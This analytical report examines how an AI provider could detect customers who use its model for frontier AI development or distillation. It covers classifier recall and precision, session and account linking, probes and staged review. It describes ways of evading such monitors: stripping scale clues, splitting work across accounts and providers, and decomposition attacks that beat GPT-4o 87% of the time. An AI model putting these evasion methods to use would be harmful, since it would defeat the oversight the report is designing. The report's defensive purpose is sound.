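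Real examples could come from public training code for open models or from the provider's own engineers, but these have their own biases. A classifier trained on Anthropic's code might partly learn to recognise Anthropic's file names and coding habits. Matched pairs would reduce this problem. Staff could take a request about 4,096 chips, change the number to 8 along with everything that depends on it, and label the new version as permitted. The rest of the text stays the same, so the classifier has to separate the two by scale. If staff delete the number, the text no longer determines the right label, and the provider needs a policy for such requests.

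Purpose is harder to label than scale. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, tries to separate research that only studies models from research that makes them more capable. It places interpretability in the first group, along with experiments that train a model to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, in order to study it. Its examples of work that enhances or scales AI are better use of graphics processors and reinforcement-learning methods that patch vulnerabilities in existing systems. This distinction is sensible for whole projects but hard to apply to individual requests. An interpretability researcher also wants to use graphics processors efficiently, and many people would call patching vulnerabilities safety work.

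Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who criticised the hidden safeguard, is a borderline case. He complained in Interconnects that he could no longer trust the best available model for work in his own field, model building. His requests would probably look much like a rival's, and whether they count as violations depends on whether the provider treats open models as competition.

The draft treaty that Scher's paper builds on, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would handle such cases through a division that interprets its categories of restricted research, answers researchers' questions and moves the boundary as conditions change. The categories include the design of more efficient AI chips. A provider would need something similar on a smaller scale, if only because a training run that was among the largest in the world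 in 2024 may be routine for a mid-sized company two years later, and the provider would then have to relabel its old examples.

Labelling policy also determines what counts as an error. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes Anthropic explaining that Fable 5's safeguards include a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid a flag. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic said its cybersecurity classifiers would keep blocking some benign or borderline uses out of caution, and it defined false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". On that definition, a harmless request that the margin is meant to block is not a false positive. A low false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider also publishes its labelling rule. A margin would be especially disruptive for AI development, because without clues of scale, most machine learning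 code looks neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden.

### Requests, sessions and internal activations

A whole session usually contains more clues than a single request. An engineer may ask a bland question about a scheduler, but a coding agent then opens the configuration files and reads the job names. Scoring each request separately can miss these clues. According to Anthropic's March report, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's usage analysis labels as distinct tasks.

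Anthropic's study of agentic coding gives some idea of what session-level analysis can do. A model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine types of work. In more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, automatic records confirmed that code had changed. A classifier could also infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as project context, file names and vocabulary. However, it chose among 23 broad occupational groups, and the users had no reason to disguise their jobs. There is also no automatic record, like the one for code changes, that shows whether the code was for a frontier model.

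The provider also has to decide how to combine scores within a session. Averaging them can hide one revealing file among hours of routine work. Taking the highest score avoids that but produces more false alarms as sessions get longer. In the same study, Anthropic found that a typical session had about four exchanges, each leading to around ten actions by Claude. If each of those 40 actions had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 4% of harmless sessions would trigger at least one. The real figure would probably be lower, because neighbouring actions resemble each other. Session scores also build up slowly, so the model may have given much of its help before the total crosses the threshold. This problem gets worse when the provider combines evidence over weeks or across accounts.

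Classifiers can also use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, instead of the text. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Developers train the weights on labelled examples so that a high total indicates the forbidden use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, probes need much less computation than a second language model, add very little delay and can sometimes detect a problem when the text looks harmless. But they may generalise poorly to unfamiliar examples, and they usually need retraining for each new model. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within about four months, so it would have had to retrain any probes repeatedly.

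A probe might help when the clues are indirect. If a capable model recognises from the structure of some code that it is part of a very large training system, the model's activations may reflect that even if this isn't stated in the text. But the model computes its activations from the text it receives, so if a stripped-down request is identical to a student's, the activations will be identical too, and a probe will do no better than a text classifier.

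The Frontier Model Forum suggests sending ambiguous cases to human reviewers, who may judge them better than a machine. To enforce this rule, reviewers would need to understand large-scale training, and most people who do are engineers at frontier developers. A provider that used its own engineers would show them a competitor's private code. Honest customers would worry too, because some of the flagged code would be theirs.

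### Measuring what the classifier misses

There appears to be no published test of how well any classifier detects AI research. Scher proposes running classifiers on prompts, tool use and outputs to enforce an international ban on such research, and expects only "a small difficulty" in adding it to the uses that AI companies already screen for. This is probably right about the engineering, since the companies already have the software, but it is little evidence of how accurate the classifiers would be, because Scher deliberately leaves open which research the ban would cover. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 has sections on testing its cybersecurity safeguards, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, but it has no such section for the frontier-development classifier.

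A provider that tests its classifier only on violations like those it has already caught can badly overstate its recall, because the test leaves out the kinds the classifier misses. Suppose rivals send 100 forbidden requests, 30 of which mention the project's size, and the classifier flags 27 of those 30 and none of the other 70. If the test set contains only requests that mention size, the provider will measure a recall of 90%, although the true figure is 27%. Retraining on the confirmed cases may make this worse, because the classifier gets better at recognising requests that mention size and learns nothing about the rest.

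The direct solution is to review a random sample of unflagged requests, but violations are too rare for this to work well. If one unflagged request in 10,000 is a violation, reviewers have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including one, and they may not recognise it. Sampling only sessions that involve model training would improve the odds, but it would miss any violation that the first filter failed to identify as model training.

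A provider could test its classifier by planting violations. Staff or contractors would open ordinary accounts, work on realistic frontier projects and record how often the classifier flagged them, without warning the people who review the alarms. Because the provider knows that every planted project is a violation, it can calculate the classifier's recall on those projects. If the classifier flagged 40 of 50, estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Believable projects are expensive, because each needs a large codebase and logs from real or well-simulated training runs. The testers should hide nothing in some projects and remove every clue they can in others.

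A provider can more easily get examples of real frontier work from its own development logs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic could remove its name and other identifying details from some of these sessions, run the classifier on them and count how many it flags. It would need to keep those sessions out of the classifier's training data, or the result would overstate how much frontier work the classifier catches.

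Someone would still have to label the sessions, since much of what a frontier developer does is ordinary software work. Anthropic's examples of how its staff used Mythos 5 include an engineer adding an optional setting to two Claude Code tools and a project to translate safety test prompts. Staff at least know what each session was for, which reviewers of customer traffic often don't. But Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so a model would probably have to do most of the labelling, with people checking a sample.

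A classifier would probably have higher recall on these logs than on actual rivals' traffic. Anthropic's engineers have no reason to hide their work from Claude, and a rival may use different chips and programming tools and write its comments in another language. The logs are therefore more useful for showing that a classifier fails than for showing that it works, since one that misses most of the frontier work in them is unlikely to catch rivals who hide theirs.

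Anthropic could also compare how often the classifier flags different customers' requests. It expects some other frontier developers to use Claude, and it presumably knows who several of them are. If the classifier flagged their requests no more often than those of ordinary software companies, it would probably be missing most frontier work. A higher rate would be encouraging, but Anthropic couldn't calculate recall from it, because nobody outside those developers knows how many of their requests contribute to a frontier model.

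Outside researchers could measure some of this. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three external research institutions design and run studies of Claude usage through a privacy-preserving tool. A similar study could estimate how much traffic involves training models and the scale users state. To measure recall, the researchers would also need access to the classifier's decisions and a set of known violations, such as planted projects.

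## Setting the alarm threshold when violators are rare

If a provider lowers its classifier's alarm threshold, it catches more rival developers but also flags more honest customers. The share of flags that are correct depends mainly on how rare rival developers are and how often the classifier flags honest customers.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Among *N* customers, *bN* are violators, and the classifier flags *rbN* of these. It also flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* permitted customers. Precision is the number of flagged violators divided by the number of all flagged customers, and *N* cancels out:

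precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here the evidence is a flag, and the formula gives the probability that a flagged customer is a violator.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 200 are violators, and that its classifier has a recall of 95%. It flags 190 violators. The rest depends on the false positive rate:

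| False positive rate | Violators flagged | Permitted customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190 | 9,998 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 190 | about 1,000 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 190 | about 100 | 66% |

With one violator in every 5,000 customers, a classifier that wrongly flags only one permitted customer in 1,000 will produce flags that are wrong about five times out of six. A flag multiplies the odds that a customer is a violator by the recall divided by the false positive rate. The provider therefore needs a false positive rate of about one in 5,300 for a flag to be as likely right as wrong, and about one in 47,000 for 90% precision.

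Better recall does little for precision. In the middle row, perfect recall would raise precision only from 16.0% to 16.7%. The provider still wants high recall, because recall determines how many rivals the safeguard affects, but it can prevent large numbers of false alarms only by reducing the false positive rate.

The table makes this look easier than it is, because it holds recall fixed. If the provider raises the threshold on the same classifier, it flags fewer legitimate customers but also fewer violators. Suppose cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% this way reduces recall from 95% to 40%. Precision rises from 16% to 44%, but the classifier now misses 120 of the 200 violators instead of 10.

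The base rate matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. The same software, with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, would have a precision of 16% if there were 20 violators and 95% if there were 2,000.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to confirm. If a provider tests its classifier on 1,000 customers it knows to be honest and gets no false alarms, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, it would need to test about 30,000 honest customers and get no false alarms.

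### What a mistake costs

The right threshold depends on what the provider does to the customers it flags. Let *L* be the harm it prevents by acting against a real violator, *C* the harm it does by acting against a permitted customer, and *p* the probability that a particular customer is a violator. Acting is worthwhile if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If missing a violator is 50 times as bad as wrongly flagging a permitted customer, the provider should act when the probability that a customer is a violator exceeds about 2%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should act only above 50%. The provider should apply this test to customers just above the alarm threshold, who are less likely to be violators than the average flagged customer. Even if 10% of all flagged customers are violators, many flags may therefore not be worth acting on.

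This is one reason to use different thresholds for different responses, with a much lower one for a fallback than for a ban.

*L* is harder to estimate for frontier AI development. Debugging one training script saves a rival perhaps a day, whereas a single answer can contribute to a biological weapon. Help with development adds up over thousands of requests, so the provider can tolerate missing many of them as long as it eventually identifies the customer.

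### Flagging requests or customers

Error rates per request can make a classifier look much more accurate than its customers will find it. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.01% per request and a permitted customer makes 10,000 requests. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A customer that makes 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of triggering a false flag, and one that makes 100,000 is almost certain to trigger one. Coding agents reach these volumes quickly. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that a session typically involves around 40 actions. If each action counts as one request, a team of ten people who each run one session per working day would make 10,000 requests in about five weeks. To keep the team's risk of a false flag over those five weeks at 1%, the provider would need a false positive rate of about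 one in a million requests.

In practice, false flags are correlated, because an engineer keeps sending material from the same project. If the classifier wrongly flags a file once, it will probably flag it every time. In an extreme case, all the false flags might fall on 1% of customers. The overall rate would still be 0.01% per request, but the rate for those customers would be 1%. Over 10,000 requests, each of them would collect about 100 false flags and look exactly like a persistent violator, while other customers would collect none.

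A provider might therefore wait for several flags before it acts against an account. If errors are independent, waiting for five flags cuts the chance of a false alarm for the customer with 10,000 requests from 63% to about 0.4%. It doesn't protect customers whose own code repeatedly triggers the classifier, and a permitted customer with 100,000 requests would still have about a 97% chance of reaching five false flags. Measuring flags as a share of requests corrects for customer size, but a rival developer could then lower its share by also requesting payroll code and web pages.

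Precision can also differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by request or by customer. The first row of the table has 190 flagged violators and 9,998 flagged permitted customers. If each violator triggers 1,000 flags and each permitted customer triggers one, 95% of flagged requests come from violators, although only 1.9% of flagged customers are violators. A provider could truthfully publish either number. The request figure describes what reviewers would find in a random sample of flags, but the customer figure matters if every flag leads to a suspension.

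### How many flagged organisations could be rivals?

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic estimated that most of the affected traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, a figure Willison preserved. Converting that share to a number of organisations requires a customer count, and the available one is poor. *Anthropic AI Statistics*, a page by the software vendor Panto, gives more than 300,000 business customers. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous analysis, dates that count to October 2025, eight months before the launch.

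On that count, 0.1% is about 300 organisations. The true ceiling in June was probably higher because Anthropic was growing quickly. If the number of customers had doubled, the ceiling would be 600. Anthropic also didn't define "organizations", which may not mean the same as business customers.

The organisations where the flags were concentrated could therefore have included at most a few hundred rivals. The number was probably much smaller, because few companies pretrain large general-purpose models. If 30 of them used Fable 5 and the safeguard affected all 30, they would make up a tenth of the 300 organisations. The share would be higher if rivals held several accounts each, and lower if some used other models or escaped detection.

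The remaining organisations would not all be errors by Anthropic's standards, since the safeguard targeted tasks regardless of who was doing them. But a small flagged share is not evidence that most flagged customers are rivals. The middle row of the table also has only about 0.12% of customers flagged, and five of six of those flags are wrong.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives a different view of how common violations are. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that customers who broke the company's policies or terms accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, calculated that this came to between $814 million and $1.14 billion for the first half of the year.

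This figure covers all violations, including misuse unrelated to competing models. Fried reports that some outside experts believe much of it comes from distillation, but the filing does not break it down. The figure also leaves out violators Anthropic has not found. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) explains that the estimate counts revenue from accounts before Anthropic limited or ended their access, and that it may change as the company uncovers more.

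Violators could provide a large share of revenue even if they were a tiny share of customers. If each had paid $5 million, 163 violators would account for about $815 million but only roughly 0.05% of 300,000 customers. Something like this is possible at Anthropic because its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

A provider can use this by looking hardest at its largest accounts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. If 100 of the 200 violators in the illustration were among 11,900 such customers, the base rate in that group would be 0.84% instead of 0.02%. A classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 89% in that group and about 9% among everyone else. The provider could then use a lower threshold for large accounts, at least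 until rivals learned to spread their spending over small ones.

In August and September, Anthropic expanded its systems for spotting violations, and EconoTimes reported that the company expects the revenue share to shrink. The share could shrink because Anthropic catches violators sooner, before they have paid much, or because violators have become better at hiding, and the share alone can't distinguish the two.

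### Adding stages of review

A provider can make the decision in stages, running a cheap screen on all traffic, having a stronger model examine whatever the screen flags, and sending human reviewers only the cases that remain. Continuing the illustration, suppose the screen has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose also that the stronger model and the human reviewers each keep 90% of the violators they receive and clear 95% of the permitted customers.

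| After this stage | Violators still flagged | Permitted customers still flagged | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen | 190 | 9,998 | 1.9% | 95% |
| Stronger model | 171 | 500 | 25% | 86% |
| Human review | 154 | 25 | 86% | 77% |

Precision rises from 1.9% to 86%, and the overall false positive rate falls to 0.0025%, which would be very hard to achieve with a single classifier. But the later stages also clear 36 violators whom the screen had flagged. Later stages can only remove flags, so they can't recover the 10 violators whom the screen missed. A low threshold for the screen therefore makes sense, since the later stages can remove false positives.

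The middle stage also makes human review practical. If a case takes two hours, reviewing all 10,188 accounts flagged by the screen would take about eleven people a full year. Reviewing the 671 that the stronger model passes on to reviewers would take one person less than a year.

These results depend heavily on each stage making different mistakes from the one before. The permitted customers that a screen for frontier development wrongly flags are those whose work most resembles it, so they are also the hardest for the next model to clear. If the stronger model cleared only half of them, precision after the second stage would be 3.3% instead of 25%, and human reviewers would receive more than 5,000 cases.

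Each stage helps more when it gets new information than when it gets the same text again, because even a more intelligent reader can't recover a chip count that the request leaves out. The screen might check one request, the stronger model might read the whole session, and the reviewer might look at the account's history and the customer's answer to a question about the project.

Review also takes time. A screen can act before the model finishes answering, but a reviewer may need days, during which a rival continues to work. One compromise is to fall back to a weaker model as soon as the screen flags a customer, and to suspend the account only after human review. In the illustration, about 10,000 honest customers wrongly flagged by the screen would sometimes get an answer from a weaker model, but only the 25 still wrongly flagged after review would lose their accounts.

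### An 85% cut in biology fallbacks

A provider can also reduce false alarms by improving the classifier. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reported that a new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

There was a lot of room for improvement because Anthropic had intentionally released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that many were harmless. It judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. In the threshold formula, *L* was potentially catastrophic, so even a very small probability of misuse justified a fallback.

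Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the rules that define permitted and restricted content, and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks to the less capable Opus 5 when they ask about symptoms, lab results or biology homework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

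Anthropic gave no recall figure for the old or the new classifier. It said only that it had verified that the new one "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean catching 99% of that content or 80%, and the difference matters a great deal when the content concerns biological weapons.

The 85% figure can't fill this gap, because almost all the old fallbacks came from harmless requests. If the old classifier triggered 1,000 fallbacks, 10 of them for dangerous requests, the new one would trigger 150. Precision would rise from 1% to 6.7% if the new classifier still caught all 10 dangerous requests, and to 5.3% if it caught only 8. Users would notice the same improvement in both cases, although in the second a fifth of the dangerous requests that used to trigger a fallback would get through.

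Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that now better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. That is plausible, since it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules. But its diagram of the change also shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous content, which always risks letting some of it through. Anthropic could separate the two effects by publishing the share of a fixed set of dangerous requests that each version catches. An attacker would learn very little from one overall percentage about which requests get through.

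The classifier for frontier development may be harder to improve this way. Much of the gain in biology probably came from exempting large groups of questions that are harmless whoever asks them, such as those about lab results. Programming also has harmless groups, such as work on web pages and payroll systems, but a narrow classifier for frontier development should already ignore them. The remaining requests involve code for training models, and a harmless request of this kind can be identical to a forbidden one.

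### What banks know about their alarms

Banks have dealt with rare violators for decades. The law requires them to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones, a duty known as anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring. Most criminals' payments look like everyone else's, and some criminals keep theirs small to avoid notice. Typically, software raises an alert, an analyst investigates it, and the bank sends a report to the government if the analyst can't explain the transaction.

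AML Intelligence (2025), a trade news site, reported that the Dutch financial intelligence unit received almost 3.5 million reports of unusual transactions in 2024, up from 2.3 million in 2023. That is roughly one report for every five people in the Netherlands. Crime is unlikely to have grown by half in a year, so most of the increase probably comes from changes in how institutions report transactions.

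One possible cause is defensive reporting. A regulator can fine a bank that fails to report a criminal, but an unnecessary report takes only a little of the bank's staff time, and investigators have to handle the extra reports. The bank therefore has a reason to set its threshold lower than investigators would like. The Dutch figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since new rules or new types of reporting institution could also raise the total.

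It is hard to find out how many reports are useful. US banks send theirs to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which gives law enforcement agencies access. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the banks' reports or how the reports affect their cases. As a result, GAO noted, FinCEN can't tell banks how effective their reports are.

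GAO's earlier *Bank Secrecy Act* report, from 2019, found that the Treasury and some agencies measured things such as how many reports filed under the act led to investigations, but did not consistently share the results. Industry representatives told the auditors that the reports took a lot of work to produce and that they wanted more feedback on whether the reports were useful.

Better numbers exist for the simpler reports that American banks must also file on cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not anything looks suspicious. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). In 2023 alone, agencies accessed less than 3% of them. GAO also found that agencies consider the reports useful.

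The 5.4% doesn't measure precision, because an agent may open a report and find nothing, and an unopened report may describe a real crime. It is also little guide to how well banks recognise suspicious behaviour, because the reporting rule depends only on the amount of cash. But it does show what can happen when an alarm has a fixed trigger. The threshold has not changed since 1972, so inflation has steadily pushed more ordinary transactions over it. GAO suggested that FinCEN could raise the threshold or exempt more transactions, after studying which reports law enforcement is least likely to open.

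An AI provider could study its flags in the same way and drop the triggers that reviewers never act on. It would have to be careful, because reviewers may ignore a trigger when they lack the time or expertise to investigate it.

People in the industry often say that 90% to 95% of banks' AML alerts are false positives, but this figure is poorly sourced and usually appears without a published count of alerts and their outcomes. It describes the share of alerts that are false, whereas the false positive rate used here is the share of legitimate customers who trigger an alert. If the figure is right, the alerts' precision would be 5% to 10%, which is better than the 1.9% in the first row of the illustration.

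Even as an estimate of precision, the number depends on what "false" means. It could mean that an analyst closed the alert, that investigators ignored the report or that no court convicted anyone. A bank can reliably count only the first from its own records, and an analyst who closes an alert may be wrong. GAO's findings make it doubtful that anyone could calculate rates for the other two definitions across the United States. The AML record therefore gives little support for any particular false alarm rate, though it is good evidence that a large monitoring system can run for decades without anyone knowing how accurate it is.

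### Where the bank comparison fails

The law requires banks to report suspected money laundering, but an AI provider has no such duty to enforce a clause in its own contract. Enforcement can lose the provider revenue, because a wrongly blocked customer may go elsewhere and a violator left alone keeps paying. Anthropic warned in its filing that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue growth, as EconoTimes reported. But a provider also gains commercially from slowing a competitor, whereas a bank gains little from reporting a money launderer. It is hard to predict whether these pressures would produce too many flags or too few, but there is no reason to expect the defensive over-reporting seen in banking.

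A false alarm also affects the customer differently than at a bank. When a bank files a report, the payment often goes through and the customer never hears about it, whereas a flag on Fable 5 immediately changes which model answers. A provider could copy the banks by answering in full and sending the case to a reviewer without telling the customer. Honest customers would lose some privacy but none of the model's help, and a rival testing which requests get flagged would learn nothing. But the rival would keep all the help it received before the review ended, so this approach is better for finding violators than for slowing them down.

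The largest difference between banks and AI providers is the feedback they get. Banks learn about some of their misses because police sometimes ask for records on a customer the bank never flagged, or prosecutors bring a case against one. AI providers mostly hear from customers who believe they were flagged by mistake, since violators who weren't caught have no reason to appeal.

A provider could get some of this feedback by keeping its detection methods separate and comparing their results. Suppose the classifier identifies 60 violators, tip-offs and payment records identify 40, and 20 names appear on both lists. The classifier found 20 of the other methods' 40, so its recall is about 50% and there are about 120 violators in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and then counting the marked ones in a second catch.

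This estimate is right only if being caught by one method doesn't make a violator more likely to be caught by the other. That probably isn't true of rival developers, because one that removes every clue from its code is also likely to hide who owns its accounts. Such a developer would appear on neither list, so the provider would overestimate its recall.

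## Connecting work split across requests, accounts and providers

A rival developer can split its work so that each request, account or provider involves only a small part of it. Banks have long dealt with a similar problem called structuring, in which customers split up cash transactions to avoid having them reported. An American bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer might deposit $9,000 at one branch in the morning and $9,000 at another in the afternoon.

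A bank must treat several cash deposits as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day, so in this case it would report $18,000. A customer can get around this rule by waiting until the next day, but structuring is itself a crime under section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code. Prosecutors have to show that the customer split the money to avoid a report, but not that it came from a crime. Banks therefore look for runs of deposits just below the threshold.

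A restaurant that takes in $9,000 a day makes much the same deposits as a money launderer. American tax investigators seized money from many small businesses because of deposits like these. Congress limited the seizures in 2019, after complaints that much of the money had been earned legally.

An AI provider can also act against concealment when it can't prove the violation being concealed. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins. The work had plausible medical uses, and the biology classifier mostly let it through by design. Anthropic banned the accounts without having to settle what the toxins were for, because the researchers were using Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

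### Adding up weak evidence

Deposits are easy to add up because they are all in dollars, but to add up requests, a provider needs to estimate how much each one changes the odds that the customer is a violator.

Take the earlier illustration, in which one customer in 5,000 is a violator, so the starting odds are 1 to 4,999. Suppose a certain kind of request is 1.2 times as likely to come from a violator as from a permitted customer. One such request means almost nothing. If the requests are independent, though, each one multiplies the odds by 1.2, and after *n* of them

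odds = 1.2ⁿ / 4,999.

Fifty requests multiply the odds by about 9,100, to roughly 1.8 to 1, a probability of 65%. If the customer instead sends five requests from each of ten accounts, each account's odds are multiplied by only 2.5 and reach about 1 to 2,009. A provider using any sensible threshold would not flag an account at those odds. If the provider discovers that one customer controls all ten accounts, it can combine the evidence, which brings the odds back to 1.8 to 1.

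Splitting work between providers has the same effect. With 25 requests at each of two providers, each sees odds of about 1 to 52. Both would probably leave the customer alone, although together they hold enough evidence to investigate.

Real requests are not independent, which weakens the evidence considerably. An engineer may send ten versions of the same question before the code works. If fifty requests concern only five problems, they may provide little more evidence than five independent requests, which would leave the odds near 1 to 2,009.

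A second kind of dependence limits the odds that a customer is a rival. Suppose that among a million customers there are 200 rivals and 2,000 harmless companies that train smaller models and send exactly the same kinds of request. The first few requests help separate these 2,200 customers from people who build websites. Further requests add nothing, because both groups are equally likely to send them. The odds can't rise above 1 to 10 until the provider finds something that rivals do and the other 2,000 companies don't.

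Linking accounts can also create false evidence. Ten unrelated students who each send five such requests through the same reseller would look like one customer who sent fifty. If the provider merged their accounts by mistake, it would calculate odds of 1.8 to 1 against them, even though each student's requests gave it almost no reason for suspicion.

### Monitors that read a sequence

A provider can also give the whole sequence of requests to a model and ask what they would accomplish together. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). They divided harmful tasks into steps that each looked harmless, including questions, image requests and work for agents. The split tasks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

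The researchers then added a small, cheap model that judged all the steps so far each time a new one arrived. With a carefully written prompt, this monitor had a 93% defence success rate, outperforming the reasoning model o3-mini in the same role. It also remained effective when they mixed unrelated tasks into the sequence.

This is good evidence that a monitor can detect a purpose that isn't visible in any single step. But those tasks were harmful once reassembled. A reassembled frontier AI project is a large piece of engineering, which the monitor would still need to distinguish from smaller or permitted projects. The monitor also received the steps as one sequence. When a customer spreads them over several accounts, the provider first has to work out which steps belong together.

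A case in Anthropic's September report shows how little a single exchange can reveal. A China-based studio used Claude to run thousands of fake personas on dating apps, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations Anthropic sampled.

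A sequence monitor for development help might need to cover months of work. Rereading all of it each time a request arrives would take a lot of compute, so the provider would probably have to store a short summary of each session and judge the summaries instead. These could leave out details that seemed unimportant when the summary was written but mattered months later.

### What gave distillation campaigns away

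The best evidence that providers can connect split activity comes from distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

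The September report covered campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories: the same three plus Alibaba, Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. It gave totals for five of them, covering different periods, that add up to about 190 million exchanges, including over 151 million by Alibaba between May and July. The increase since February may partly reflect better detection.

The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory published on September 8, 2026. It names five of the seven companies Anthropic accused and adds StepFun. It describes activity since at least late 2024 against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

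OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, which the models generate before answering and OpenAI withholds from customers.

The campaigns differed a great deal in how much traffic went through each account:

| Campaign | Period counted | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
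| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax against Claude | Up to February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba against Claude | April 22 to June 5 | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Zhipu against Claude | Ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 2,800 |
| Xiaomi against Claude | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |
| Moonshot relaying its customers' requests to Claude | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
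| Campaign against OpenAI | July 24 and 25 | About 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

Four prompts in two days is fewer than many ordinary users send. Moonshot's relay averaged about six requests per account per day. A limit on each account's volume would have missed both campaigns, so the providers must have relied on something the accounts had in common.

Repetition was one such thing. Anthropic cited a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless by itself. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Alibaba's pipeline added the same instruction to every request. A rival that rewords its prompts still needs many examples of the same skill.

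The accounts also had links unrelated to the text. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts. Anthropic also found links using network addresses, request metadata (the technical information attached to each request) and signs of shared infrastructure. The US agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than expected for their price.

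These links often lead to a reseller rather than a laboratory. Chinese developers buy access through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk under false identities and forward their customers' requests. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that assumed each network belonged to one company would have wrongly attributed those requests to Alibaba.

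Anthropic needed more specific evidence to name a laboratory. Request metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic confirmed the timing of MiniMax's campaign by comparing it with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

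Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic described its evidence in some detail but did not publish the underlying logs. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Anthropic's finding that Moonshot used a similar technique against Claude gives the accusation some support.

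The government advisory includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The advisory is therefore a poor guide to when particular campaigns happened, though the mismatch doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

### How long the campaigns ran, and how soon they returned

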